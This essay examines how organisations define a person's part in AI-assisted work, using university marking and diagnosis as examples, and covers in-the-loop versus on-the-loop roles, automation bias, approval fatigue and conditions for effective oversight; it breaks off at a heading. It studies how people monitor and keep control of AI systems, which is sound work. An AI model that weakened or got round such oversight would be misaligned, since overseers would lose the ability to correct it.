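# Which tasks to keep for people in AI-assisted university and professional work, and how to define their part in the reasoning

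## Why a person's place in AI-assisted work needs defining

In AI-assisted work, an AI system does some of the tasks that lead to a decision or a document, and people do the rest. For example, a lecturer on a large first-year course might receive 300 essays from the university's marking system on Monday, each with a draft mark and a paragraph of comments, and have to release the marks by Friday. Department policy requires a member of staff to review every mark, but she also has her usual teaching that week and cannot read 300 essays closely. She can open some of them, check the list for unusual marks, and release the results.

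The policy doesn't specify what she is there to do, and her week would look quite different depending on the answer. If she is there to catch wrong marks, she has to read essays, starting with those the system is most likely to have misjudged. If she is there because the university owes a failing student an explanation from someone who knows the work, she must be able to explain every fail, and it matters less whether she reads the clear passes. If the department mainly wants a name on the mark sheet in case of an appeal, pressing the button would be enough, but students could fairly object to being told that a person had reviewed their work.

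A doctor who signs a discharge letter that software drafted from the notes is in much the same position, and so is a programmer who approves code she did not write. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that industry guidelines, policy recommendations and on-screen messages all urge users to "audit", "review" or "double-check" what AI systems produce, but that users have almost no effective means of doing so.

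### Workflows and agents

An AI-assisted workflow is a sequence of tasks leading to a piece of work or a decision, some done by an AI system and some by people. In marking, the tasks include collecting the essays, checking them for copied text, comparing each with the marking criteria, settling on a mark, writing comments and releasing the result. Software that only checks for copied text does one of these tasks for the lecturer. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each step, and it can do nearly all of them. Unlike a chatbot, which answers the question it is given, a marking agent would open each file, look up the references, write the comments and fill in the mark sheet. If it opened the wrong version of an essay at the start, the lecturer would see only a plausible mark at the end.

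The newest AI models can finish tasks with checkable answers that would take a person about a week, according to a press report on the latest tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (cited in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). OpenAI's figures for its own research are lower. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments without human intervention, and an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

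But the length of the tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to its judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. TechRadar adds that, at OpenAI, assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Marking an essay is closer to this kind of work than to writing code that can be tested automatically. A wrong mark also looks like a right one, since both consist of a number and a fluent paragraph.

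### Four stages and ten levels

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have a standard model for recording who does what. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published it in 2000, and the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes it. The model starts from a simplified account in which a person takes in information, makes sense of it and holds it in mind, decides, and responds. A machine can take over four corresponding functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

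For the lecturer, acquiring information means getting the essays into readable form. If the system drops a diagram or an appendix at this stage, every later stage works from an incomplete essay. Analysis means comparing the essay with the marking criteria and summing up its strengths and faults. Choosing means using that summary to decide on a mark, such as 62, and acting means entering the mark on the student's record.

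Hornbæk and colleagues point out that a system that goes beyond analysis to make a choice must rely on assumptions, stated or unstated, about costs and values. For example, a mark of 62 for an essay depends on how far a fresh argument makes up for careless referencing. A borderline mark also depends on whether it is worse to pass a weak essay or to fail a decent one. The marking system applies some answer to both questions, whether or not anyone in the department chose it.

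The scale runs from 1, where the person gets no help from the computer, to 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the person. It applies most directly to making choices.

| Level | What the computer does | What it would mean for the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The lecturer marks unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every grade band, with the criteria for each |
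| 3 | Narrows the options | It shows two or three likely bands |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes 62, and she enters a mark herself |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It releases the 62 once she clicks |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It releases the 62 on Friday unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It releases the marks and sends her the list |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | She can look up what it released |
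| 9 | Informs the person only if it so decides | It tells her about the cases it selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | She has no part |

"A member of staff reviews every mark" could describe level 4, 5 or 6. If the lecturer falls ill on Wednesday, the students wait for their marks at level 5, but at level 6 they receive 300 marks that no person has looked at. This is roughly the difference between having a person "in the loop" and having a person "on the loop".

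A single level for the whole workflow would also hide how the lecturer's control differs between stages. If she sees only the summary and the number, she can veto the 62, but she has almost no control over the reading behind it and little basis for rejecting it, because the system acquired and analysed the information by itself.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant the model to guide design. A designer should judge a proposed level first by its effect on human performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm its outcomes could do. It is uncertain whether the model can predict the effect on human performance. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human work with automation, agree with one of their critics that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the predictions do not match real-life observations as they should. The stages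 and levels are still useful for writing down who does what, but a department would have to measure how well a lecturer reviews at level 5.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of why a reviewer may do badly, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is older than any of these systems and is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator gets whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Most of these tasks involve either checking that the automatic system works or taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it does not.

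Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An operator who once ran a plant smoothly by hand may handle the controls like a beginner after years of watching it run itself. He also needs to be more skilled than average, because something has probably already gone wrong when he takes over. His knowledge of the process fades too, since people readily recall what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching without practice is a weak substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, the lecturer may have marked by hand for fifteen years, but a colleague who joins this autumn and only ever reviews draft marks never acquires that skill.

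The operator must also know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators, she reported, might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Similarly, a marker who has read forty essays knows that half the class has misread the question and which textbook the misreading came from, while a reviewer who opens a single essay because its mark looks odd lacks that context.

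Watching is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone asked to tick a box beside each of 300 marks could likewise do so without considering the marks.

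The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and they then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. He cannot follow its calculations at its speed, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why his judgement should prevail when the two differ. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The lecturer faces the same problem whenever she would have given an essay ten marks fewer than the system did. No instrument can measure the essay's true mark, so the department needs to decide beforehand whose mark counts and why.

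She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested having operators control the system by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. She advised against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

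The loss of practice and the dullness of watching carry over to the lecturer, but the time pressure does so only partly. Much of the 1983 paper concerns processes that can run out of control in minutes or seconds, while an essay stays the same until someone reads it. Bainbridge ended by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. A lecturer with 300 marks due on Friday, however, is under a good part of that pressure.

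Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that overseeing an agent itself wears down the abilities that overseeing requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on users' own reports and early studies, so its claims still need testing. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and keeping track of a plan with many steps is much harder than judging one page. They seem right about the burden, but this does not establish that people will fail to adapt to it.

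### Automation bias, anchoring and the out-of-the-loop problem

Lost skill and lost attention are slow to show. A reviewer can also go wrong on her first day, with her skills intact.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a writer might let a spell-checker change a client's surname even though the client's letter, with the correct spelling, is on the desk. In the lecturer's case, the draft comment praises the referencing in an essay that she can see has no references, but she gives this evidence too little weight and approves the mark of 68.

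Anchoring is the tendency of the first answer a person sees to pull their later judgement towards it. A shopper who reads "was £200, now £120" finds £120 cheap for a coat that she would otherwise have valued at £80. This can happen even when no evidence contradicts the first figure. Mitchell and colleagues write that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. So a lecturer who first sees the AI's mark of 62 may read the essay carefully and settle on 60, when she would otherwise have given it 54. Telling her to read more carefully may not help, because the difference comes from seeing the AI's mark first.

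The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in performance when a person has to take back a task that automation has been doing for her. She has lost track of the situation and, over a longer period, some of the skill. For example, a driver follows a satnav through an unfamiliar city for an hour, the battery dies, and she does not know where she is or which way she has been heading. The lecturer is in the same position if the marking system fails with 140 essays still to mark. She faces a milder version when a student asks why he got 48 and she has to read his essay for the first time while he waits.

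These faults need different remedies. Asking the lecturer to write down her own mark before she sees the draft is meant to reduce anchoring, and would do little for a colleague who never learned to mark. Regular practice at marking by hand would help that colleague, but a practised marker can still be swayed by a 68 stated with confidence.

### Two questions

An organisation that uses AI must decide which tasks in a workflow should keep a person and what that person must do there. It can get one decision right and the other wrong. A department might rightly decide that no student should fail without a lecturer's judgement, but then give the lecturer only a list of fails and a button to confirm them. Or it might write a demanding role for someone who checks the formatting of 300 feedback sheets, which software could do well enough alone.

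Bainbridge reported in 1983 that several writers already thought dividing tasks by what people and machines each do best was not enough to decide which tasks people should keep. They objected that this approach ignores how the two work together and how the person keeps her skill and motivation. What machines do best also changes from year to year, so if people do whatever tasks remain, their role changes without anyone having decided that it should.

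How to define a person's part in the reasoning is a question of wording as much as of principle. The phrase "reviews every mark" doesn't specify what a lecturer must read before a mark goes out, what she must decide for herself, or what she should be able to explain to a student who got 48.

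## Contributing to a decision and overseeing it

If a lecturer falls ill, the marks are delayed when the system needs her approval, but not when it only gives her time to object. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use this difference to define "in the loop" and "on the loop". They criticise the use of "human in the loop" for very different arrangements, such as an annotator whom a learning system keeps asking to label examples and a manager who could in theory override an automated hiring recommendation. The labelling stops if the annotator goes home, but the hiring continues without the manager.

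### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux consider a person to be in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution, and they compare her to a gate. They consider a person to be on the loop, and compare her to a switch, if the process produces its outputs when nobody outside it intervenes, but she can step in to prevent, change or override an output, or to interfere with the process itself.

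The marking system can calculate a mark of 62 without the lecturer, but if the mark doesn't take effect until she confirms it, she is a gate. This is true even if she gives little thought to confirming it.

Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale of automation, although on the scale this step looks like any other, with slightly more authority passing to the computer. A lecturer may see the same screen and the same mark of 62 at both levels, but at level 5 the mark counts because she approved it, while at level 6 it counts because the time for a veto ran out. Baum and Laux don't want to replace the scale, which still describes how much authority the machine has.

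A switch who does nothing will perhaps go unnoticed, whereas students will soon complain about an idle gate. Even a switch who watches carefully and leaves a mark alone has made no causal difference to that mark. Baum and Laux still think her watching matters, because she would have stopped a bad mark, and they regard this restraint as a large part of good oversight. If she changes the 62 to 54, she becomes necessary for that result, although the process can still run without her.

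A person's role also depends on the decision in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. A marking system could also combine different roles. It might hold every fail until the lecturer confirms it, release the passes on Friday unless she objects, and correct the spelling in its own comments without supervision. She would then be in the loop for the fails and on the loop for the passes. A department that tells students there is "a human in the loop" therefore tells them little unless it specifies which decisions it means.

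### Correcting during, after and in advance

Baum and Laux divide the work of people on the loop by when they make corrections. In synchronous correction, a person watches the process and can act before an output takes effect. For example, a tutor in a computer lab might follow an AI assistant's conversations with students on a screen and interrupt when it is about to give someone the wrong formula.

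In asynchronous correction, the overseer reviews what the system has already done and changes how it will behave later. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months studying eight tutors on a statistics course at a German university who oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their weekly exercises. Each tutor read anonymised logs of the conversations, looked for undesirable behaviour by the assistant, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor read a confusing explanation in a log, the student had already received it, so the tutor could only help students who came later.

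Even that help was limited, because the teaching team used the tutors' feedback only once to update the assistant. The team wanted to check the feedback's quality before exposing students to changes based on it. The tutors were unsure whether their corrections mattered, and they remained unsure after the interface was redesigned. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make overseers feel they have an impact when they cannot see their interventions reach the system or the students. The study covered one course with eight tutors, but the problem seems likely to arise wherever people review logs and never learn what happened to their comments.

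In anticipatory correction, someone sets limits on what the system may do before it acts. For example, a department could decide before term that the marking system may not award a fail, may not change a mark after release, and must send any essay with missing pages to a lecturer. Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary software design on three grounds: the limits apply to a process in live use, they suit a particular setting, and people can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. If nobody could revise the rule about fails, it would be part of the software's design rather than anticipatory correction.

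The person setting limits judges whether the system's permitted actions are narrow enough, whereas a reviewer judges whether a given decision was acceptable. Baum and Laux expect limits to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, and in too many places, for anyone to review each action. That seems plausible, but limits only help with dangers that someone foresaw. For example, a rule against automated failing grades would not stop the system from wrongly giving a weak essay a 68.

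### What oversight adds

Being able to interfere is not enough to make someone an overseer. A caretaker could stop the marking by unplugging the university's server, but nobody would say he oversees it. Baum and Laux add that an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the AI system's risks.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more fully, as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the role and trained them for it, so a lecturer who notices an odd mark by chance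 isn't overseeing the system.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a record that someone opened all 300 marks is evidence of activity, but not of reduced harm. They describe three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last.

The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. If the marking software crashes, the lecturer marks the remaining essays. This is easy to arrange when the failure is obvious, but a system can keep running past its limits. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that systems will hand over control when they meet an unusual case. Systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their abilities, and even one that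 detects high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case on.

Error detection is harder, since the person must notice that a finished, plausible output is wrong and decide whether to override it. The lecturer has to notice that the essay with a 68 misquotes its main source. The third aim, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would separately. This requires the person to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones unchanged. A lecturer who lowers twenty marks that were too high and twenty that were correct has detected twenty errors, but the class may be no better off. An organisation that wants synergy therefore has to count the harm its reviewers do as well as the harm they prevent.

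One person can rarely do all of this. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight, using a hospital as their example.

| Layer | In the hospital | What it could mean for the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient | The lecturer changes one student's mark before release |
| Systemic | A system designer looks for declining accuracy over many cases and eventually retrains the model | A module leader finds that the system marks essays by second-language writers too low, and has it adjusted |
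| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | The university's quality office finds that the marking breaks its own rules, and suspends the system |

The lecturer could read every essay by a second-language writer and still miss the module leader's problem, because a difference of two marks on a single essay is within the range of ordinary disagreement. It only looks like a fault when forty similar essays are all marked two too low. The module leader's yearly figures also will not help the one student whose essay the system confused with someone else's.

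### Four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer with a title, training and a place in one of these layers can still be ineffective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person must meet four conditions to reliably reduce a risk. She needs causal power (there is an action that would avert the risk), epistemic access (she knows enough to choose it), self-control (she can carry it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to).

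England's 2020 school exams illustrate oversight without causal power. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm based on schools' past results to standardise grades. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but however well its members understood the problem, they had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

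Sterz and colleagues distinguish an option that only seems to exist, such as a broken stop button, from one that exists but is unattractive. The lecturer has causal power if she can hold back all 300 marks and explain herself to the head of department, even if she never does, but not if the student records system ignores the new mark she types in. An overseer doesn't need power over the AI system itself. Sterz and colleagues suggest that, for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

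Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. It first transcribes the applicant's answers, and the transcription is worse when the sound is poor and worse still when the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager who saw only a score of 41 could not tell a weak answer from a garbled transcript. In their example, the manager also has a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad audio, so he knows when to ignore the score and judge the interview himself. Sterz and colleagues similarly point out that the EU AI Act's list of oversight measures includes understanding a system's output but not its input.

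An overseer lacks self-control when she cannot direct her own attention and actions. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. She has a stop button and knows when to press it, but she isn't paying attention when she needs to. Exhaustion can have the same effect, for example on a lecturer who reaches the last hundred essays at eleven at night. Self-control therefore depends partly on how the job is designed, as the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited also suggest.

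Sterz and colleagues illustrate the need for fitting intentions with a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, and uses all three to do harm. More ordinary cases involve an overseer who wants to avoid trouble. If she must file a report every time she overrules the system, and doubts that she could justify it well, she may let a mark stand that she believes is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can therefore discourage overseers from intervening, but that having to explain themselves can also encourage them to pay attention.

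According to Sterz and colleagues, meeting the first three conditions also makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. Ofqual's advisers were not responsible in this sense for what the algorithm did to the grades, because they could not change it. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal definitions of responsibility may differ from this moral one.

The four conditions are more useful for finding out why an arrangement fails than for showing that one works. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Epistemic access is particularly hard to establish in advance. A lecturer who has "sufficient knowledge" that a mark is wrong has more or less caught the error already, so a department can't confirm from her job description that she has this knowledge. It would have to see how she handles some wrong marks.

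### A signature, a batch of marks and a doctor

Suppose university rules require a professor to sign every fail, and he signs forty in two minutes without opening an essay. Baum and Laux count him as in the loop because no fail can take effect without him, but he isn't overseeing the decisions. He has causal power, since he could refuse to sign, but he knows nothing about the essays that would give him a reason to. The university can truthfully say that a human approved every fail, even though his approval gives the students no added protection. The EDPS similarly holds that if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

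The second case is less clear because the lecturer doesn't check the marks straight away. The system finishes marking on Tuesday and holds the results, she goes through them on Thursday, and the students see them on Friday. Baum and Laux classify this as "synchronous with latency" rather than correction after the event, because she can step in before a mark takes effect, however long the marks have been waiting.

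But they describe their own example as "decisions released only after batch review", which could mean two things. If the marks go out on Friday whether or not she has opened the list, she is a switch, with three days to intervene. If the system will not release them until she ticks "reviewed", she is a gate by their own definition. A department could easily believe it had the second arrangement when its software was set up for the first. It can find out by asking what happens on Friday if nobody has looked. Even as a gate, she might release all 300 marks with a single tick, so requiring her to review the batch doesn't guarantee that she has considered any particular student.

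Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can combine. In their example, a radiologist examines a head scan for bleeding with an AI tool that highlights suspicious regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. She is a user of the tool when she reads the image and makes the diagnosis, and she is also a gate if the hospital requires her diagnosis before treatment. She acts as an overseer when she overrides a wrong output and reports the pattern of errors to the people responsible for the system.

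A radiologist may look at the same scan as a user of an AI tool and as its overseer, but she has different questions to answer in each role. As a user she wants to know what is wrong with this patient, while as an overseer she has to ask whether the tool is failing and who needs to know. If she corrects the same false alarm twenty times without telling anyone, she has looked after those twenty patients well but neglected the oversight, because the next patient may see a colleague who trusts the tool.

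### One person in both roles

Combining the roles saves money and is sometimes unavoidable, because the person using the system may be the only one who understands the case. But it gives that person duties that can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who uses an AI system to select candidates for interview and must also guard against the system's unfairness. His job as a manager is to invite only the best candidates, which gives him a reason to accept the system's ranking even when he should doubt it. Overseeing the system may require him to invite some candidates it ranked lower, who therefore look weaker on paper.

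The lecturer has a similar conflict, because she needs the marks out by Friday and every problem she finds makes that less likely. The design of AI agents creates the same conflict for their users. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user pursues her own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing their consequences. The user started the agent because she wanted the job finished, but she must also decide whether to stop it.

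Baum and Laux also see an advantage in the double role. Someone who takes part in the work stays engaged and familiar with it, though she may lose the critical distance that oversight needs. They suggest two remedies. The first is to add an overseer elsewhere in the organisation who has no part in the individual decisions. In marking, this could be a colleague from another course who reviews the pattern of marks each term and can require changes. The second is to interrupt the user's agreement with the system, for example with an independent benchmark that shows where both may be wrong. A second marker could grade thirty of the essays without seeing the system's marks or the lecturer's, and the department would then show the lecturer the cases where he disagreed with both.

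Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension, and each has its own difficulties. A colleague who reviews patterns each term is too late to help the student who got the wrong mark in October. Adding people can also weaken everyone's sense of duty. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave the problem to the other. Distance can also make the work less satisfying. The statistics tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues, who had no part in the conversations they reviewed, found the work repetitive and missed contact with the students. A second marker's grade is a limited benchmark because it is only another opinion about an essay. It can show the lecturer where to look again, but not who was right.

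For marks that matter a great deal, the second remedy seems the better place to start, because it can change a decision before the student receives it. The first is better suited to finding faults that can't be seen in any single essay. A department that can staff only one would have to decide which kind of mistake concerns it more.

### Whether a required approval is oversight

Baum and Laux also conclude that oversight is always a role on the loop, so a person whose approval the process requires is not overseeing it by giving that approval. Many people will find this odd, and it conflicts with ordinary usage. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, treat keeping a human in the loop as a common way to provide oversight, and they include validating outputs and making decisions among that person's tasks.

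Some legal usage is too. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is headed "Human oversight". For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, it forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Their confirmation is a gate by Baum and Laux's definition. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls the rule an "enhanced human oversight requirement" and allows one of the two people to be the system's user.

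Baum and Laux do not discuss this rule, but their general reply is that they are proposing clearer terms, not explaining what the Act means by its own. They also allow one person to hold both roles, so they could say that each of the two confirmers is a required approver of the decision to act and, separately, an overseer of the matching system. Their main argument is that a required approval does not by itself supply oversight, because someone can click "approve" on every case without exercising any judgement.

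That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that oversight must be on the loop. The requirement that an overseer be prepared and actually monitor the system already excludes the professor who signs forty fails unread. Two lecturers might read every essay with equal care, one having to approve each mark and the other able to veto it. They would prevent the same errors, and if both fell ill, the first arrangement would be safer. It would be strange to say that only the second lecturer oversees the marking. Baum and Laux reach their conclusion by assuming that an overseer, by definition, stands outside the process, and a reader who doesn't share that assumption need not accept the conclusion.

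Researchers have also not settled whether an overseer must be outside the process. Baum and Laux both co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*, whose definition of oversight does not require this. In its air traffic control example, each decision by a controller to accept or override an AI suggestion counts as oversight.

Whether a person is a gate or a switch determines what happens when she does nothing. Baum and Laux are right that this doesn't settle whether she is overseeing the system. Oversight depends on her preparation, what she monitors and what she can change, and a gate can meet those conditions as well as a switch can. A policy that only requires a lecturer to approve every fail creates a gate but doesn't ensure oversight, since the professor with his forty signatures complies with it.

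## What makes a role a reasoning role

To rule out the professor's forty unread signatures, a university would have to specify which parts of the thinking he must do himself.

A person in a reasoning role must reach a judgement from the evidence and be able to defend it without relying on the system's answer. A person in an approval role accepts, edits or rejects an output that the system has produced. An approver may think hard about an output such as an essay, but the role does not require her to read it.

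### The parts of a professional judgement

To give a mark or a diagnosis, someone has to frame the question, choose the evidence, form and weigh rival answers, decide, give reasons and be accountable to the person affected. People rarely do these things in a fixed order. A doctor, for example, may return to her original question after seeing a test result.

*Medicine Beyond Machines* (Ferreira, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) describes diagnosis roughly as follows. It begins before the patient speaks, with how he walks in and sits down. The doctor then chooses each question based on the last answer, and notices what the patient leaves out. When she puts the findings together, considering too many possibilities leads to needless tests, while settling on one too early can mean missing a dangerous disease. Her decision also depends on what the patient wants and can manage.

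Other writers divide the work differently. *A scoping review of clinical reasoning research with Asian healthcare professionals* quotes Simmons's definition, which covers gathering and analysing information, judging its significance and weighing possible actions, but not explaining the result to the patient. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* reports that researchers use many terms for clinical reasoning and rarely define them. The seven parts are therefore a working list, which a department could divide differently.

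Suppose a history student answers an essay question by arguing that the question rests on a false assumption. The marking system proposes a mark of 52 and a comment that he hasn't answered the question. In a hospital, diagnostic software proposes gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, for a patient with vague abdominal pain. The patient might instead have mesenteric ischaemia, a dangerous loss of blood supply to the gut.

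| Part | The essay | The diagnosis | What an approval role leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Did he miss the point or challenge it? | Is this a minor complaint or an emergency? | Nothing |
| Choosing evidence | Which passages and sources matter? | What to ask, examine and test? | Nothing |
| Forming rival answers | 52 for a misreading, or 70 for an original argument | Gastritis or mesenteric ischaemia | Nothing, unless she thinks of a rival herself |
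| Weighing them | Does his argument hold up? | How likely is each, and how bad would it be to miss it? | Only what she can weigh from the output |
| Deciding | Settling the mark | Treating him or ordering a scan | Accepting, editing or rejecting |
| Giving reasons | The comment | The note in his record | Editing a draft |
| Answering to the person affected | Explaining the mark to him | Explaining the diagnosis to him | All of it |

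An approver must still answer to the student or patient, but she has done little of the work that would prepare her to do so. If the student tells the lecturer that he was challenging the question, she may be considering a mark of 70 for the first time. Ferreira and colleagues fear that doctors who use AI in this way will become "passive validators" of its output.

Help from an AI system doesn't by itself turn a reasoning role into an approval role. In the original version of the abdominal pain example, Ferreira and colleagues imagine a hurried doctor who leans towards gastritis until a language model suggests mesenteric ischaemia. He then goes back to the patient and orders a critical test. The doctor reasons more because the model gave him an alternative diagnosis. The example is hypothetical and comes from an opinion article, so it doesn't show how often doctors respond like this.

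### Judgements formed independently or through the system

Baum and Laux point out that two people can have the same power over a decision but reach their judgements differently. One forms her judgement independently of the system, though she may take its output into account, while the other forms hers through the system. The difference is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means.

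Their example of independent judgement is a judge who receives a computer's estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending. He weighs it alongside his own legal reasoning, knowledge of the case and impressions of the person. For judgement through a system, they describe a surgeon whose augmented-reality display combines earlier scans, live sensor data and AI classifications of tissue in her field of view. The display shows her boundaries and danger zones she could not otherwise see.

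In their third example, a doctor oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. She can override its priorities and change its alarm thresholds. But after long use, she has learned to recognise danger in the patterns the system predicts, and she still sees patients this way even when she overrules it. The judge and the surgeon are gates, because nothing happens without them, while the intensive-care doctor is a switch. How someone forms a judgement is therefore separate from whether the process needs her.

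The judge is a weak example because the risk score may heavily influence his sentence even if he could have formed his own view. In a footnote, Baum and Laux cite work by Green and Chen showing that algorithmic risk assessments can change people's decisions and sometimes make them worse or less fair. Anchoring can likewise sway a lecturer who could have marked the essay unaided. A role description therefore needs a stronger standard than what a person could do in principle.

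The surgeon raises the opposite difficulty, because a person can depend on an instrument and still reason. An astronomer can't see Jupiter's moons without a telescope, but she can reason about their orbits. If the display marks where a tumour ends, the surgeon may be unable to defend that boundary without it, but she can still decide whether to cut close to a nerve there and defend that decision herself. Within the same operation, she can have a reasoning role for one question and depend on the system for another.

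Baum and Laux are most concerned about the intensive-care doctor, since an overseer needs some ability to assess patients independently of the system. They accept that this independence is a matter of degree. Her dependence would also be hard to detect, because she would keep what she has learned from the screen even after it was switched off.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments discussing autonomous weapons had already found that having a person present was not enough. Many agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they lacked a detailed account of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control.

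Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. In their example, a man watching the Wimbledon final goes to make coffee when Federer is about to win. He comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off the television. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the man's belief that Federer won this year is true and he has good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

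A machine can be right in the same lucky way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that told wolves from huskies without error. Researchers then found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, so nobody is properly in control. Similarly, a supplier's engineers might know that their marking system penalises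 unusual arguments and assume that lecturers will correct for it, while the lecturers take responsibility for the marks without knowing about the fault.

Meaningful human control is a property of a whole arrangement, while a reasoning role belongs to a particular person deciding a particular question. The reasons a system follows can come from designers, policy-makers or legislators instead of the person operating it, and people may disagree about whose count. So a marking system could in theory meet both conditions for control without any lecturer reading an essay, if it reliably followed the department's reasons and someone understood it and took responsibility for it. But no one would have thought about the student's essay. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it.

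### Two working tests

These accounts suggest two working tests for whether someone is reasoning about a case.

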